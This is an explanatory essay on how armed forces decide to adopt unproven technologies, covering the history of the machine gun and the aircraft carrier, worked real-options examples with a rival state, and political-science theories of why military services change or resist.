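# How militaries adopt uncertain technologies, and what that predicts for the AI race

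## What does it mean for a military to adopt a technology whose value is unknown?

Military adoption is the process by which an armed force takes a new technology into regular use, along with the doctrine, units and training it needs. Armed forces usually have to decide on adoption in peacetime, before any war has shown what the technology is worth. An army considering the machine gun in 1890 faced this problem, as does a defence ministry considering frontier AI (the most capable general AI models available at a given time) in 2026. Armed forces can buy in quantity and reorganise, experiment on a small scale, or not adopt the technology at all, and they may learn only in battle whether they chose well. Historians and political scientists study such choices as military innovation, though they disagree about what that term covers.

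A service is one branch of the armed forces, such as an army, navy or air force, with its own budget and career paths. Its doctrine is its agreed account of how it intends to fight. Its force structure is the number and kind of units it keeps and how it organises them. A tank is only equipment, but putting all the tanks into separate divisions changes force structure, and sending those divisions ahead of the infantry changes doctrine. These last two changes tend to hurt officers who have built careers in the units that must shrink or be disbanded.

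### Invention, purchase, adoption and diffusion

Invention produces a working device or a new idea, and purchase gives a military service the device. Adoption also requires people who know what to do with the device and units that can do it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology or method through one armed force or from one state to others.

The aircraft carrier passed through these stages in several navies. Kelsey Atherton, a defence journalist, describes this history in Inkstick Media's *Unmaking Modern Strategy*. The Royal Navy produced the first carrier, HMS *Furious*, in 1917, but it remained unclear what ship-launched aircraft were good for until the Second World War was under way. In the United States, field experiments, war games and pressure from naval aviators gradually changed the carrier's role from spotting for battleships to serving as a mobile airfield. The Japanese navy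 reached a similar view. Both navies built on British experience and got much more out of the carrier than the British did.

Governments often fail to distinguish buying a technology from adopting it. In *Putting Innovation into Practice*, Lewis, Knoll and colleagues (2020) reviewed the offices the Pentagon had set up to promote innovation and found that most concentrated on acquiring technology. They inferred that American defence officials often use "innovation" to mean buying something new. Their employer, CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, was often unclear about the term too. Of 22 CNA publications with "innovation" in the title, abstract or keywords, ten neither defined nor described it.

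### Two definitions of military innovation

Scholars have had the same trouble. In 2006 Adam Grissom reviewed about twenty years of research and concluded that the field tacitly defined a military innovation as, roughly, "a change in operational praxis that produces a significant increase in military effectiveness". Operational praxis means what units in the field do. He remarked that few of his colleagues would consider studying a counterproductive policy as an innovation. Grissom was describing his colleagues' habits, but some later writers took his description as a rule.

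In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck proposed a neutral alternative. They define military innovation as changes in the conduct of warfare "designed to increase the ability of a military ...", as quoted by Inkstick Media. According to a blogger's summary of their article, *Defining Military Innovation*, they arrived at this definition after comparing almost a hundred academic works, and they treat innovation as a process of invention, incubation and implementation. Because a change only has to be designed to increase power, one that completes this process and then fails in battle still counts as an innovation.

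The neutral definition has its own problems. It depends on intentions, which are hard to establish when one officer wants to win the next war and another wants to protect his branch's budget. And because it doesn't test results, it might count every reorganisation with ambitious stated aims as an innovation. Requiring the change to be large addresses the second problem but not the first. With that requirement, a military innovation is a major change in how a force fights, whether the change makes the force more or less effective.

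The choice of definition matters partly because effectiveness shows only in war, so under the tacit definition nobody can tell at the time of the decision whether a service is innovating. More seriously, the tacit definition removes the failures from the evidence. Suppose that twenty armies in different circumstances consider an unproven device. Twelve adopt it, of which three gain by it in the next war and nine waste their money. Eight refuse it, of which two suffer for the refusal and six lose nothing. A historian who collects successful innovations and notorious refusals will find only the three armies that gained and the two that suffered, and the lesson will seem to be that everyone should adopt. But in the full record, three-quarters of the adopters wasted their money, and the same share of refusers lost nothing.

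Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, observes that scholars of military change sometimes ask why a force did not reform under intense pressure, but rarely study cases where refusing was demonstrably correct. Kendrick Kuo argues in *Dangerous Changes* that innovation can make a state less effective, and is most likely to do so when the state's commitments outstrip its resources.

It is harder to say how many such cases are missing. For *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen searched the American record extensively and reported finding no clear-cut case of bad innovation. The mistakes he found were failures to innovate. This should temper any suspicion that most innovations are secretly disasters, but it concerns one rich country, which could perhaps afford to keep its old capabilities alongside the new ones more often than others could.

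### Five things the buyer does not know

A military service considering an unproven technology does not know whether it will work, what to use it for, which war it will be used in, how the enemy will respond, or whether the organisation can absorb it. Armies had the machine gun in some form for about half a century before 1914, and it illustrates all five uncertainties.

For a long time, it was reasonable to ask whether machine guns would work. Richard Gatling invented his gun in 1862, and salesmen demonstrated it on the battlefields of the American Civil War. State troops bought many, but the US Army bought none, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Machine Guns* (1942). Reliability was still a problem in 1909, when the US Army adopted the Benét–Mercié as its first standard automatic weapon. The gun was cheap and portable, with only 25 parts, but its fine machining tolerances caused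 frequent jams in the field, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Strange Early History of American Machine Guns*.

The infantry found the same gun too light to sustain fire, and so unsuitable for defence, while the cavalry complained that it jammed. The Army expected one gun to do the work of two, a heavy machine gun and a light automatic weapon that a soldier could carry forward, and nobody yet understood that it needed both. Better engineering would have helped the cavalry, but the Army would still have had to work out what the gun was for.

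A weapon's value also depends on which war it will be used in. European armies of the late nineteenth century did much of their fighting in the colonies, and many soldiers thought it wrong to use machine guns against "civilized troops", according to the U.S. Naval Institute article. Colonial experience therefore left the gun's value against such troops unsettled. Knowing which war one will fight can matter more than judging the technology correctly. Carl Conetta of the Project on Defense Alternatives, a think tank, argues in *We Can See Clearly Now* (2006) that Germany's neglect of the aircraft carrier was not a critical failing in the Second World War, given the war that Germany chose to start.

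The enemy's response was perhaps the hardest thing to predict. Early drill instructions in English generally directed commanders to use a unit's machine guns singly, because a group would attract concentrated enemy fire. This was a sensible guess, but the German army made a different one. According to 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the First World War, it adopted the machine gun late but assigned the guns to regiments instead of battalions so that commanders could group them, and in 1914 it used them better than its enemies did. The value of grouping presumably depended on how quickly enemy artillery could find the guns, which armies could not learn on a firing range.

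Finally, an army may own a good weapon but have no settled place for it in its units or doctrine. According to Vickers MG, a website on the history of the Vickers gun, the British army first bought the Maxim gun in 1887 and issued one instructional gun per battalion from 1890. It ran courses on the obsolete Gardner and Nordenfelt guns until 1894, and in 1897 some infantry battalions still had no Maxim. It began issuing two guns per battalion in 1909, twenty-two years after the first purchase. In the First World War it formed machine-gun battalions of 64 guns each. The American case was worse in one respect, because the US Army did not write automatic weapons into its combat doctrine at all, despite the efforts of William Crozier, its chief of ordnance.

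Some of this delay was surely inertia, which theories of why some services change and others resist do much to explain. But outsiders can't easily tell inertia from uncertainty, because an officer who dislikes a new weapon for threatening his regiment can truthfully say before the war that nobody has proved its worth.

### Why peacetime teaches so little

A manufacturer finds out fairly soon whether customers want a product, but a military service in peacetime may go decades without comparable evidence of a technology's value. Trials and exercises help answer only some of the five questions. Trials can establish whether a gun jams. Exercises give some indication of what to use it for and whether ordinary troops can handle it. They reveal little about the coming war or the enemy's response, because the officers who design them have to make assumptions about both.

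Before 1914, some officers were right about the machine gun's value, but their superiors had no dependable way to tell them from equally confident advocates of other weapons who were wrong. Instructors at the British army's School of Musketry explored concentrated machine-gun fire on courses that assumed two guns to a battalion. According to Vickers MG's *Pre-Great War*, they acknowledged the potential of such fire, which the army realised only much later. Individual advocates got further on paper. Kenny's (2024) thesis, *The Development of Machine Gun*, traces much of machine-gun doctrine to John Henry Parker, an American officer who drew on his experience in the Spanish–American War of 1898. R.V.K. Applin, a British officer, took up Parker's work in 1910, and the Allied armies adopted Parker's ideas during the First World War.

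Small wars provide some feedback on a new technology, but that feedback can be misleading. Small Wars Journal's *Contemporary American Military Innovation* warns that after years of low-intensity conflict, American forces risk false confidence in innovations that have succeeded only in such conflicts, though many are meant for a major war against a near-equal. The same warning would have applied to a colonial army with a few Maxim guns.

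### Why past choices look easy

Once a war has settled the five questions, it is hard to remember that they were ever open. Conetta writes that histories of military revolutions treat victory as a prize for vision, when it was the verification of a hypothesis, and treat earlier doubts as mostly groundless. The problem of choosing correctly then becomes one of overcoming obstruction, or in his words, "getting it done" replaces "getting it right". He adds that even during the 1940 attack on France, most of the German general staff did not fully appreciate what their own forces might achieve.

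Accounts of the machine gun tend to overstate how long armies neglected it. Daniel Kenda, in a thesis for the US Army's staff college, writes that the world's armies had roughly fifty years before 1914 to adopt the weapon and perfect its use, and that none saw fit to do so. A reviewer at Forgotten Weapons, discussing David Armstrong's history *Bullets and Bureaucrats*, asks why Europe sent a generation of young men walking into machine guns after such long exposure to them. The question is a good one, but the fifty years are misleading, because the gun of 1862 was a hand-cranked Gatling and the fully automatic Maxim came more than twenty years later. By 1914 the armies of all the main European powers had bought machine guns. Most of them had still failed at adoption, because they had not worked out how to use the guns, but that is much less surprising than failing to see the weapon's value.

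Hindsight even distorted beliefs about how many guns each army had. 1914-1918-online attributes the myth that Germany had far more machine guns than its opponents in 1914 to the efficiency of the German gunners. People mistook the effect of better organisation for that of a larger purchase.

This does not excuse the armies of 1914. Historians looking back can also excuse too much by arguing that nobody could have known. A battalion that still lacked its gun ten years after the first purchase is weak evidence that its army was weighing doubts carefully. A fair judgement depends on what a service could reasonably have learned at the time and whether it tried. Current writing about military technology seldom encourages that patience. A contributor to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, complains that stock phrases about revolutions and "inflection points" make it easier to interpret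 history and predict the future, but not to do either accurately, and lead officers to equate innovation with effectiveness.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to hurry

The considerations so far favour waiting. A service that waits keeps its money and its existing units, and it may learn from somebody else's war. Economists would call this the option value of waiting. Conetta thinks that Britain and the United States suffered at the start of the Second World War for having delayed, but that the delay also spared them the risk of committing to a mistaken design, and that the early adopters showed everyone else what worked.

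The rival, however, faces the same five questions and may answer them differently. If nobody knows what a device can do, nobody can rule out that it will win the first campaign for the side that has it, and a state that loses that campaign badly enough learns the device's value too late to act on it. Not knowing what the device can do is a reason to wait, but it usually also leaves a state unsure what a rival will gain from it, which is a reason to hurry. An inconclusive trial may therefore lead one general staff to postpone its order and another to double it.

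## When should a military wait, hedge or commit early?

Firms face a similar choice when they decide whether to build a factory now or later, and economists have worked out much of the logic. Dixit and Pindyck argue in *Investment under Uncertainty* that the expected return has to cover both the cost of the investment and the option value of waiting, which the firm gives up by investing now. Waiting has value because a firm can seldom undo an investment and uncertainty continues after the decision.

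*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives an example of a project that is profitable today but still worth postponing. The project pays 3.2 for certain. It costs 3 today, and next year it will cost either 2 or 4, with equal chances. Investing now earns 0.2. Waiting a year, and investing only if the cost has fallen, earns 1.2 half of the time, or 0.6 on average.

The advice changes if the firm can learn the cost only by doing the work. In another of Pindyck's examples, a firm pays 1 for the first phase of a project. Half the time that finishes the job, and half the time the firm finds that it needs a second phase costing 4. The finished project pays 2.8. The expected cost of finishing is 3, so a firm that commits to finishing loses 0.2 on average. But a firm that stops if it needs the second phase gains 0.4 on average. Waiting would not help, because the firm learns nothing about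 the cost until it starts.

An armed force usually faces both kinds of uncertainty at once. It can wait for news about the enemy's plans, or about how a weapon performed in someone else's war, because that news will arrive whether or not the force spends anything. But it has to try the weapon to learn whether its own soldiers can keep it running.

### A worked example

Suppose that an army is considering whether to reorganise around a new weapon. Reorganising costs 10, in whatever units one likes. If the weapon works, the army gains 30. If it fails, the army has also given up older capabilities, and their loss costs a further 5. Let *p* be the probability that the weapon works. Committing now is worth

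30*p* − 10 − 5(1 − *p*) = 35*p* − 15.

At *p* = 0.4 this equals −1, so an army that could only commit or refuse should refuse until *p* rises above about 0.43.

Now give the army a trial that costs 1 and settles the question. If the weapon works, the army reorganises and nets 20. If it fails, the army stops there, having lost only the price of the trial. Running the trial first is worth

20*p* − 1,

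which is 7 at *p* = 0.4. The weapon is no likelier to work than before. The army has simply stopped paying 15 to discover a failure, which at these odds saves it 9 on average for a price of 1.

The trial is better than immediate commitment by 14 − 15*p*, so an army with no rival should commit without a trial only if *p* exceeds 14/15, meaning it is more than 93 per cent sure of the weapon. The trial is also better than refusing outright for any *p* above 5 per cent. Such an army should therefore test the weapon for almost any reasonable estimate of *p*.

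### Adding a rival

A rival may adopt the weapon while the trial is under way. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and let *L* be what coming second costs the waiting army if the weapon works. If the weapon fails, the rival has wasted its own money and the army loses nothing. The expected loss from waiting is then *pqL*, and the trial is worth 20*p* − 1 − *pqL*. Committing now is better when

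35*p* − 15 > 20*p* − 1 − *pqL*,

and rearranging gives

*qL* > 14/*p* − 15.

| Chance that the weapon works (*p*) | Value of committing now | Value of a trial first, with no rival | Committing wins if *qL* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −8 | 3 | 55 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 15 | 2.5 |

If the rival is as likely as not to move first (*q* = 0.5), the loss from coming second would have to exceed 110 to justify committing early at *p* = 0.2. That is nearly four times the benefit of the weapon, and means something like losing a war. At *p* = 0.8, a loss of just over 5 is enough. Fear of a rival can therefore justify a gamble on an unlikely technology, but only if coming second would be ruinous. The threshold falls steeply as *p* rises because the rival's lead is more likely to be real and the trial is less likely to save the army from a failure.

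Committing early can also be the best choice and still carry an expected loss. At *p* = 0.2 and *qL* = 60, committing is worth −8 and the trial −9, so the army should commit. With no rival, it could have run the trial and been 11 better off.

Two general staffs that agree entirely about the rival will still reach opposite conclusions for any *qL* between 2.5 and 20 if one puts *p* at 0.4 and the other at 0.8. An argument that seems to be about the enemy may therefore really be about the weapon. The weapon's advocates often supply the estimate of *p*, which gives them a good deal of influence over the decision. Frederic Scherer, an economist on Harvard's study of weapons acquisition, found that attempts to "sell" a programme were a common cause of unrealistic estimates.

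The army has some control over *q*, because a shorter trial gives the rival less time. But the example treats the rival's behaviour as a fixed probability, when a real rival may be making the same calculation. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms in that position. In the version that Steg (2016) sets out in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, both firms can adopt a technology whose cost falls over time, and the first to adopt earns extra until the other follows. Each would like to wait for a lower cost. But if one plans to adopt on a certain date, the other gains by adopting just before it, and the first then gains by going earlier still. This continues until the technology is so expensive at the planned date that going first is worth no more than coming second. Each firm has acted sensibly, but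 the higher cost of adopting early has cancelled the whole first-mover advantage.

When the gain from preemption is small enough, Fudenberg and Tirole found that both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date, with neither having a reason to move sooner. Steg's analysis suggests that this outcome may not hold up. If the firms can act only at fixed dates, however close together, racing is the only equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy. Firms that overlook very small gains can still wait together, though, so the fixed dates of defence budgets are not a strong reason to expect militaries to race. Rival states also differ from these firms in what they know about each other, which changes the game.

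### Buying information

The example assumes that a cheap and informative trial exists. Some of the best evidence on whether such trials exist comes from RAND, which studied development policy for the US Air Force. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein 1962) draws mainly on about fifty case studies of military projects. Plans usually changed during development. Of six fighter aircraft, four ended up with different engines from those their designers had planned, and three with quite different roles. Yet developers could often learn a lot early for little money. Testing a preliminary model of a jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and allowed much better predictions than a design study did, although serious problems could still appear after $150 million had been spent. In seven of the eight missile programmes Klein examined, officials' predictions of completion dates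 improved fairly continuously as work went on. He compared the developer's task to solving a crime, where the aim is to eliminate suspects quickly.

In a RAND memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that the Air Force had most reason to run competing projects when it sought a large advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. He thought it might even be worth developing several systems completely and testing them before awarding a production contract.

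To see why, suppose the worked example has three designs, each with an independent 0.4 chance of working, and each trial costs 1. Testing all three at once gives a 78 per cent chance that at least one works, and is worth about 12.7, against 7 for a single design. Testing them one at a time and stopping at the first success is worth slightly more, about 13.7, because the army can often skip a trial. Running the trials in parallel is therefore worth about 1 less but saves time, which is a good exchange if a rival may move in the meantime.

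The US Army kept its options open when it developed the Javelin anti-tank missile. According to Angelis, Ford and Dillard (2013), in *Real Options in Military System Acquisition*, it considered three guidance technologies: a laser beam that the missile would ride, a fibre-optic system and a forward-looking infrared system. It paid for tests that let it choose whichever did best. In an article on the same programme, they calculate that the Army paid less for this choice than it was worth, but could have saved more by dividing the money differently among the three.

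Parallel projects have drawbacks besides their cost. Scherer, commenting on Klein's paper, warned that they spread scarce engineering talent thinly, and said he had seen project managers break down when they had too many alternatives to handle. The benefit of parallel projects also depends on the designs failing for separate reasons. If nobody has worked out what the weapon is for, three designs of it will probably all fail.

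In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen turned this reasoning into advice for whole armed forces. A service facing uncertainty can buy weapons that stay useful in many kinds of war, which he calls Type I flexibility and which is usually expensive. Or it can buy information by prototyping several alternatives and delaying large purchases until it knows more, which he calls Type II flexibility and prefers for new technology. His main evidence is the American guided missile. *The Path to Prototype Warfare* (Kozloski, 2017) retells the case. Nobody knew how to proceed with missiles at the end of the Second World War, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff funded basic research in the late 1940s and held back from mass production. When the Korean War raised demand, the Pentagon moved quickly to full-scale manufacture.

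The missile case is encouraging, but conditions were favourable. The United States had the industry to turn prototypes into an arsenal, and the war that prompted it to do so did not threaten it with defeat in the first month. A state that expects its decisive campaign at the start of a war would get much less from the same prototypes. Building prototypes also does not train anyone to command the units that will use them, or give them a career in doing so, and Rosen himself thinks careers decide whether a new way of fighting lasts.

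Militaries can also easily hedge for too long without noticing. A commentator in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, complains that campaign models rarely include the effect of earlier purchasing decisions. In one analysis of a war over Taiwan, the US Air Force would probably still have lost even with substantially more money for its existing types of equipment. The analysis could not show whether committing in fiscal year 2021 to buy long-range anti-ship missiles would have produced a winning force in time.

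### When trials reveal little

Scherer's most important disagreement with Klein was about what early tests can teach. He agreed that doubts about technical feasibility and performance fall sharply early in a project. But on his reading of the Harvard data, doubts about reliability, operating cost and military utility usually remain until late, and military utility is what the army in the example most wants to know about. Klein replied that there was much to gain from rushing aircraft and missiles into testing, but that the same was not true of rushing them into production. The fighter that officials had pushed ahead fastest needed the most extensive modifications before it entered service. Both men may be right, since an early test can expose a bad engine without showing whether anyone needs the aircraft.

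Suppose that the trial is imperfect but equally accurate for good and bad weapons, and that the army follows the result. At *p* = 0.4, a trial that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 3.6, about half as much as a perfect one. A trial that is right 60 per cent of the time is worth only 0.2, so the army has little reason to run it.

When an army faces a rival, a weaker trial strengthens the case for committing early. Committing becomes the better choice once *qL* exceeds 20 with a perfect trial, 11.5 with the 80 per cent trial and 3 with the 60 per cent trial. If only a poor trial is available, an army with nothing to fear should leave the weapon alone, but an army with a dangerous rival should buy it because waiting for the trial isn't worth the risk.

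In *The Futures Problem* (War on the Rocks), Benjamin Jensen and Neil Hollenbeck argue that large military exercises become "too big to fail" because bureaucracies are less comfortable with bad results from larger events. They recommend many small experiments spread across operating units. Officers can report that a small experiment failed, though it probably provides less evidence about a whole campaign.

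### When only use will tell

Some facts appear only after ordinary units have used a weapon for months. The trial then has to be a small adoption, with a real unit and real training, and it will cost more than 1. At *p* = 0.4, an army without a rival could pay up to 8 for a conclusive trial and still do better than by refusing the weapon. An experimental brigade can therefore be good value even if it costs most of what a full reorganisation would. A rival makes the trial less worthwhile. If the trial costs 4, committing is the better choice once *qL* exceeds 12.5.

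The example also assumes that an army that starts late gets the full benefit of 30. If skill with the weapon takes years of practice, a late start may forfeit part of that benefit, and the forfeited part enters the inequality in the same way as *qL*. At *p* = 0.4, committing is better only if waiting forfeits more than 20 of the 30. At *p* = 0.8, the threshold is only 2.5. The need for practice can therefore be reason enough to start now, even with no rival, if almost everyone expects the technology to work, but it rarely is if the technology is doubtful.

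### When the army can change its mind

Waiting is valuable in the example because an army that commits and fails loses 15, made up of 10 spent on reorganising and 5 in lost capabilities. An army rich enough to keep its old units beside the new ones avoids losing the 5, and at *p* = 0.4 the *qL* needed to justify committing now falls from 20 to 12.5. If it can also sell or reuse most of what it bought, so that it loses only 3 in all if it fails, committing now is worth 6.2 against 7 for the trial, and a *qL* just over 2 is enough to make committing the better choice.

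The case for waiting is usually stronger for changes in force structure than for purchases. An army can often cancel a contract or put equipment to another use, but it can't quickly rebuild a regiment that it disbanded five years ago, because the people have gone. An army that buys early and reorganises late may therefore be hedging sensibly, though from outside it will look as if it has failed to adopt what it bought.

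### When the technology keeps improving

The calculation so far assumes that the weapon doesn't improve while the army waits. If a year's delay brings a better version, worth 36 instead of 30, the bar at *p* = 0.4 rises from 20 to 26. *Better Late Than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models two firms competing with a product that improves with time. Under some conditions, both firms race to enter first. Under others, one enters early with a crude product, while its competitor keeps developing, enters later with a better one, and earns more over its lifetime. A race is more likely if the first entrant can lock in the market, or if customers are too alike for a better product to find its own market.

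Military planners should probably take only limited comfort from this. In the model, the early firm has a monopoly for a while and then shares the market, but it can't use the monopoly to conquer its competitor. An army that plans to come second with a better weapon has to survive until that weapon arrives, and how long it can safely wait depends on its geography and allies as well as on the technology. Britain and the United States could be late with some weapons at the start of the Second World War partly because the sea protected them. For a state with a hostile army on its land border, *L* may be far larger for the same weapon.

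## Why do some armed services change and others resist?

The army in the worked example chose as one person would, by comparing the expected results for the whole force. A real service has branches and commanders, and some of them lose much more than others from reorganising, so two armies with the same weapon, budget and enemy may decide differently. Political scientists have offered several explanations, and they disagree about whether uncertainty makes a service less or more likely to change.

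### Civilians who take fright

The modern debate starts with Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. Posen drew on organisation theory, which holds that large organisations protect their budgets, staff and independence, and try to reduce uncertainty. A peacetime service reduces uncertainty largely by keeping to a doctrine its officers know, so that each branch can predict what the others will do. An unproven weapon makes those predictions less reliable, so services usually fit it into existing plans.

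Posen argues that a service rarely changes unless civilians force it to, except perhaps after a serious defeat. Civilians usually leave doctrine to the soldiers, but they look more closely when a foreign threat grows, and they find allies among officers with unconventional ideas, whom he calls mavericks. His best-known evidence is Britain in the 1930s, where ministers alarmed by Germany pressed the Royal Air Force to give more weight to fighter defence.

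Officers therefore become cautious when they are unsure about a weapon, but ministers who are unsure about a rival become impatient. In the terms of the worked example, the burden of reorganising falls on the officers, while the ministers worry about *L*, the loss from coming second.

*Predicting Military Innovation* (Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla, 1999), a RAND study for the US Army, tested several explanations for military innovation on Israel from 1948 to 1982, North Vietnam from 1965 to 1970, and the Chaco War of 1932–35 between Bolivia and Paraguay. It concluded that a state has reason to innovate when it faces a serious threat, wants to overturn the existing order or has fewer resources than its enemy. It also concluded, with less confidence, that a recent failure helps. But all its cases were successful innovations, so the study can't show how often a state under threat fails to innovate.

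Rosen doubts that civilians cause much change. He argues that they can speed up a change that officers have already begun, but they seldom control promotions, and a service can obey an order to innovate without changing much. The US Army did roughly this when President Kennedy pressed it to prepare for counterinsurgency. Rosen also thinks mavericks can do harm, because a loud outsider such as the American airpower advocate Billy Mitchell hardens his service against the idea. He points out that in Britain the Royal Air Force had built much of its system of command and warning before ministers intervened in 1937, and that this system made radar easy to absorb.

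Deborah Avant's *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994) suggests a partial defence of Posen, arguing that a service responds better to civilians when they are united. A British cabinet could influence army officers' careers to get what it wanted, whereas American officers answered to both a president and Congress and could exploit disagreements between them. Kennedy's failure may therefore be better evidence about divided government than about civilians in general.

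### Officers who need careers

Rosen himself argues that peacetime change begins inside the service, when respected senior officers notice a broad shift in the conditions of war and form a "theory of victory", an account of how their side would win under those conditions. They work out what units would have to do differently, then create posts in which younger officers can work that way and still be promoted.

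The other steps achieve little without the last one. Specialising in something unproven risks a captain's career, and able captains will avoid the specialty if it doesn't lead to senior command. Even if it does, the service has to wait for those captains to become generals, so Rosen advises planners to think twenty to thirty years ahead.

His evidence is better than most because it includes failures. American naval aviators, Marine specialists in amphibious landings and Army helicopter officers had senior sponsors who secured them a path to promotion. British naval aviators and American counterinsurgency officers did not, and their specialties stalled.

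The services that changed successfully did so despite uncertainty about the enemy. The US Navy had poor intelligence on Japan in the 1920s, and its officers used war games to explore what aviation and a Pacific war would generally require. According to a reviewer quoted by Rosen's publisher, innovation owed little to better intelligence about likely enemies, and tight budgets made it no harder. On this account, an officer's uncertainty about his own future affects innovation more than the general staff's uncertainty about the war.

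Rosen found that war usually doesn't speed up innovation, even though it supplies evidence that peacetime lacks. He distinguishes innovation from reform, which means doing an accepted task better. A fighting army gets plenty of feedback about its accepted tasks. To find out whether they are the right tasks, it needs a new measure of success, intelligence collected to suit that measure, and enough time left in the war to act on what it learns. The British Army grasped the tank's value only after it began to judge operations by the manpower they saved. American submarine crews learned to sink Japanese merchant ships well before the Navy understood what the sinkings were doing to Japan's economy.

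Promotion may do less than Rosen believes. In *The Future of Algorithmic Warfare Part II*, Jensen, Whyte and Cuomo (2023) cite French work on radar between the wars as a warning. The French experimented early, but they never settled on one line of development or fitted radar into their prevailing ideas about war. Jensen and his co-authors infer that a service can fund new units and promote the officers who lead them, yet still use the new equipment for old purposes.

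It is also hard to tell whether new careers cause a service to change or result from the change. A service that already believes in a weapon will naturally create careers for the people who use it. The failed cases Rosen studied don't entirely settle this, since the Royal Navy may have offered its aviators poor prospects because it doubted their aircraft.

Change does not always take a generation. Benjamin Jensen's *Forging the Sword*, which War on the Rocks reviewed, examines how the US Army has repeatedly changed its doctrine since 1975. Jensen credits small groups working outside the ordinary bureaucracy, which he calls "incubators", and networks of officers who argued for what those groups produced. But rewriting doctrine is a smaller change than founding a new branch, and Rosen's timetable is for new branches.

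### Services that compete

Civilians may also be able to force change by setting the services against each other. *The Politics of Innovative Military Doctrine* (Coté, 1996) compares two missiles that the US Navy developed for its submarines, Polaris in the 1950s and Trident II in the 1980s. Both times, national leaders feared that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based nuclear forces, and the Navy had something better to offer. The Navy promoted Polaris as an alternative to the Air Force's weapons, and the land-based forces then became better able to survive an attack. By the time of Trident II, the two services were cooperating. The Navy presented its missile as a complement to the Air Force's weapons, and the land-based forces became no safer.

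The comparison is unusually useful because the service, the type of weapon and the fear were all much the same, while relations between the services differed. Coté concludes that rivalry between the services explains more of the result than either civilian pressure or bargaining within the Navy, and that defence leaders can deliberately encourage it. Still, these are only two cases from one country. He describes the link between rivalry and the result as somewhat weaker in the Trident case, and there may also have been less left to change once Polaris had shown that missiles could be hidden at sea.

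Rivalry between services gives them a reason to move quickly when a weapon's use is uncertain. If nobody knows what a weapon will be good for, nobody knows which service will end up owning it, so a service may claim it early to keep it from another. This resembles the preemption game between firms, except that the rivals work for the same government. An early claim is poor evidence that the weapon works, because a service can win the budget for a mission long before anyone tests whether the weapon can perform it.

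### Beliefs about how to fight

In *Imagining War* (1997), Elizabeth Kier found that a service's choice between offensive and defensive doctrine depended on its culture, meaning its beliefs about the world and about how to do its job properly. She disputes the assumption in these explanations that officers everywhere want much the same things. Theorists including Posen had expected services to prefer the offensive, because an attacking army can impose its own plan. In interwar France, civilians shortened conscript service for reasons of domestic politics. French officers adopted a defensive doctrine because they believed that short-service conscripts could not attack effectively, but an army with other beliefs might have responded differently to the same law.

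Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) applies similar reasoning to whole states, comparing how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel responded to precision weapons. Soviet officers worked out the theory first, the Americans built much of the technology before they had a theory for it, and the Israelis used it in battle early but developed a theory for it late. Adamsky attributes these differences to national habits of thought.

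Culture should matter most when evidence is scarce, because officers must then rely mostly on what they already believe. In the worked example, culture would help set *p*, so two general staffs could watch the same trial and still disagree.

Critics doubt that cultural explanations help predict which services will change. Isaacson and colleagues left culture out of their framework because they thought its record was weak. They note that one prominent cultural study of Chinese strategy conceded that a theory based on power and threat would have predicted the same conclusions. An analyst can also easily infer a culture from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. To avoid this, a forecaster would have to write down a service's beliefs, based on its manuals and training, before seeing how it behaves.

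Porch makes a narrower objection in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*. He thinks France and Britain lost that campaign because they carried out their doctrines poorly, not because of the doctrines themselves. If he is right, doctrine mattered less in 1940 than Kier supposes, but her account of where it came from could still be correct.

Culture has nevertheless dominated recent work on military innovation. Griffin attributes this partly to Western armies struggling in Iraq and Afghanistan, which wanted to understand themselves and gave researchers unusual access. The approach's popularity is therefore only weak evidence in its favour. Researchers who use it have at least tried to explain change as well as habit. According to Griffin, Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff argued that a service's culture can shift when senior leaders reshape it, when it suffers an external shock,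 or when it imitates other professional forces.

### Money and organisational capital

Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that whether a state takes up an existing innovation depends on its adoption capacity. This combines the money to buy or build the technology with the organisational ability to change recruitment, training and operations to suit it. He calls these two demands financial intensity and organisational capital.

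Horowitz's later article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, breaks down these financial and organisational demands. The financial demand depends on the unit cost of the hardware and on whether the technology is commercial or purely military. The organisational demand depends on whether the innovation disrupts what the service sees as its critical task, and whether it threatens the standing of an elite, such as the fighter pilots in an air force. An expensive innovation that leaves the elite in place should favour states that are already rich, while a cheap one that threatens the elite should favour flexible organisations and could change the ranking of powers. Horowitz's example of a cheap innovation is suicide bombing, which younger armed groups took up more readily than older ones with settled methods.

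He adds that leading militaries often struggle with disruptive change because it is hard to argue for upheaval in a force that believes it is already ahead.

Cost is easier to observe than flexibility. If analysts infer that a force was flexible because it adopted a technology, the theory becomes circular, so Horowitz uses stand-ins such as an organisation's age and its spending on research. But according to an article in Small Wars Journal, the cost measure, financial intensity, does not account for forces that have to fight far from home, as American forces would, against defences designed to keep them at a distance.

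The theory has a larger gap for unproven technologies, because it applies after someone has shown other states a working way of fighting. Horowitz acknowledges that it needs adapting for technologies at an earlier stage, where he placed artificial intelligence in 2018. Before such a demonstration, adoption capacity can indicate which forces would be able to adopt a technology, but not whether they will want to.

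### Change from below

Adam Grissom, whose 2006 review supplied the tacit definition of military innovation, objected that scholars, whether they stressed civilians, careers, rivalry or culture, all explained change as something leaders impose on units. He pointed to cases in which change began in the units. German gunners in the Spanish Civil War, for instance, turned the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun on tanks, although a German army review in 1937 had dismissed it for that job.

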